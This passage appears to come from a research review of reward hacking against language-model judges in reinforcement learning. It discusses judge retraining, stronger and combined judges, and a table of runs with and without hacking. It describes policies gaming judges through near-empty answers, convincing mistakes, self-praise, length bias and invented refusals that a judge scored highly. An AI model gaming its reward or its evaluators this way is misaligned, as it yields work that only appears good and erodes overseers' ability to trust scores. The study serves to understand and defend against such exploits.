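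When a judge scores a worse answer above a better one, training pushes the policy toward the worse one. In the Boltzmann example, the answer with formulas scored 0.648 and the one that only announced them scored 1.000. With a β of 0.04, that gap multiplies the odds in favour of the announcement by exp(0.352/0.04), or about 6,600. Mahmoud and colleagues found a subtler reversal, in which the same frontier models preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubric and the starting policy when they judged without it. None of those answers was absurd, so a filter for worthless answers would not have helped.

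More detailed criteria are a natural way to break ties, but they can make reversals worse if each new criterion rewards extra content and none penalizes errors. Correcting a reversal requires changing what earns reward, for example by subtracting points for unnecessary or false statements.

### Whether retraining removes the flaws

One view is that these are local flaws that a developer can find and remove by retraining the judge. The near-empty answers support this view best. Retraining ended the collapses that Li and colleagues observed, and the judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained also rejected most strings from later attacks.

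Other cases fit it less well. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another one 10 or 20 steps later. Huang and colleagues retrained a verifier to recognize more correct answers, which also made it easier to fool. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, and the policy became more confident and less accurate.

Retraining also depends on correct labels. A person or a rule can label an empty answer as wrong with near certainty, but a plausible mistake is labelled correctly only if the labeller detects it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, would have labelled the invented refusals as excellent.

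Developers can also update a rubric or judge continually. Shan and Shao note that this lets the criteria follow changes in the policy, but warn of feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluating model. If developers train the judge on answers that an earlier version of it rewarded, an early error may become part of its standard. Retraining therefore works well for flaws that people can identify, but is much less reliable for errors that the labeller shares.

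### Whether stronger judges suffice

Stronger judges reduced reward hacking in most comparisons. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit far less often than GPT-4o-mini. In Wang's arithmetic experiments, the larger judge in each model family ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training also tended to be hacked less deeply during it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. That estimate comes from only 12 combinations of policy and judge, and its 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

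This correlation complicates the warning against static tests. Wang's judges were all general models that had not been trained specifically as judges, and they graded ordinary solutions. The studies in which static accuracy misled developers mostly involved fine-tuned judges or strange strings that a test on ordinary solutions would not include.

Judges of similar size differed widely in how well they resisted reward hacking, so knowing a judge's size did not replace testing it. Wang measured how much of a judge's remaining resistance a 0.5-billion-parameter policy overcame, from 0 (the judge accepted no more wrong answers than at the start) to 1 (it accepted all of them). Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policy scored 0.37 against a Qwen judge, 0.67 against a Llama judge and 0.85 against an OLMo judge.

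Stronger judges may also change which exploits survive. Two policies trained against Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge learned to write wrong answers that were hardly more successful than before with a separate Llama judge (0.05 and −0.18 on the same scale). Those learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judges transferred better, at 0.07 to 0.36, although some were correct answers that the scoring program had misread. A plausible reason is that only convincing mistakes get past a better judge, and these tend to convince other judges too.

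Zhou makes a related argument about combining judges. Suppose two judges are each more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and they accept a wrong answer of plausibility *s* with probabilities *a*(*s*) and *b*(*s*). If their verdicts are otherwise independent, the chance that both accept a wrong answer is the average of *a*(*s*) × *b*(*s*) over all wrong answers. Because *a*(*s*) and *b*(*s*) both rise with *s*, this is at least as large as the average of *a*(*s*) times the average of *b*(*s*), which is what fully independent errors would give.

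For example, suppose that two judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers, so both would accept 25% if their errors were independent. If their errors are independent only within each kind, both accept (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. Once training has made every wrong answer plausible, both accept 81%.

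Zhou proves that this problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The proof assumes that the judges rely on the same signal. Zhou's fix worked where a panel of three judges did not because its verifier works out its own answer without seeing the policy's, so it doesn't rely on how plausible the policy's answer looks.

Stronger judges are useful, but they can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Changing the judge's procedure, such as having it solve the problem first or quote evidence, appears to help more than using a larger model with the same procedure.

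### Whether every fixed judge eventually fails

As β approaches zero in the formula, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answers that the starting policy can write. Under enough optimization, a fixed judge therefore fails if and only if those answers are poor, however many mistakes it makes on lower-scoring ones. In the earlier illustration, an opener accepted 94% of the time would lose to right answers at every value of β.

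An exact checker of final answers can withstand unlimited optimization if the developer wants only a correct final answer. A judge of open-ended writing almost certainly can't, because it would have to correctly rank every answer a policy could produce. But real training runs end, so this argument doesn't show that a policy will hack the judge in practice. A finite run without hacking doesn't refute the view that the policy would eventually hack the judge either, because more training might have led to hacking.

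Runs without hacking are common in the experiments that report several runs or settings:

| Experiments | Runs or settings | Without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, main runs | 36 | 24 |
| Li and colleagues, original judge | 20 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues, retrained judge | 20 | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues, planted bonuses | 8 | 2 |
| Zhou, Gemma as policy and judge | 5 | 2 |
| Simonds and colleagues, prompts for the judge | 4 | 1 |

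That makes 61 of 93, or about two-thirds. The studies define hacking differently, and the researchers included several conditions because they expected no exploitation in them. Lyu and colleagues had 24 runs without exploitation. Of these, 12 used easy prompts, three had no planted patterns, and three used xVerify, a judge that accepted almost none of the strings. Only the other six combined hard prompts, planted patterns and a more vulnerable judge. The total therefore shows that hacking isn't inevitable within a short run, but it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

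Hacking sometimes appears only late in training. Liu and colleagues saw scores from GPT-OSS-120B start to climb rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the verifier trained by Huang and colleagues held up for about 450 iterations. Many of the runs in the table were shorter than that. Stopping early is one practical response, but it requires an independent check to show when to stop. Wang found that in 33 of 42 runs, accuracy on the policy's training answers peaked after hacking had begun. Most of that later gain probably came from the policy giving its best-known answer more consistently, but the result still shows that the best stopping point can differ from the onset of hacking.

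### Selection, small policies and company reports

Published cases are not a random sample of training runs. A striking failure, such as a policy that writes only "Thought Process:", is more likely to be written up than a judge that worked as intended, which may get one sentence in a model's technical report. This selection makes hacking look more common than it is. Hacking would look rarer than it is because a company may keep quiet about an exploit that embarrasses it or that others could copy, and a team can overlook hacking that its own check rewards. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

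Single runs add uncertainty. Mahmoud and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from repeating their runs with different random seeds. Three of the ten GSM8K runs with Li and colleagues' original judge collapsed, although all ten used the same settings. At that rate, a team that ran the experiment three times would see no collapse about 34% of the time and might conclude that its judge was safe.

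Most of the controlled experiments also used small policies. Li and colleagues mainly used policies with 0.5 billion parameters, Wang used 0.5 and 1.5 billion, and Lyu and colleagues used 1.5 billion. A larger policy can earn more of its reward without exploiting the judge, but it can also write more convincing mistakes, and Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find exploits outside the 14 kinds they tested. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, larger size alone did not protect against reward hacking.

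Small-scale experiments also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy. Only one of Wang's 12 combinations had a judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. A laboratory training its most capable model may have no stronger model to judge it.

Company reports show that large models have this problem too. MiniMax found length bias in a 456-billion-parameter model, and Meta's researchers found self-praise in Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI described precautions against hacking in 2025, and *Step 3.5 Flash* did the same in 2026.

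These disclosures are more useful as evidence that companies take precautions than as measurements. MiniMax and Moonshot AI give no rates for the behaviour they guarded against, and OpenAI does not say whether a language model assigned the reward in its calculator-hacking case. DeepSeek claimed in 2026 that the scoring in *DeepSeek-V4* is very robust. To assess such a claim, an outside reader would need to know which tasks the model grader scored, how its scores compared with an independent check during training, and what the highest-scoring answers looked like.
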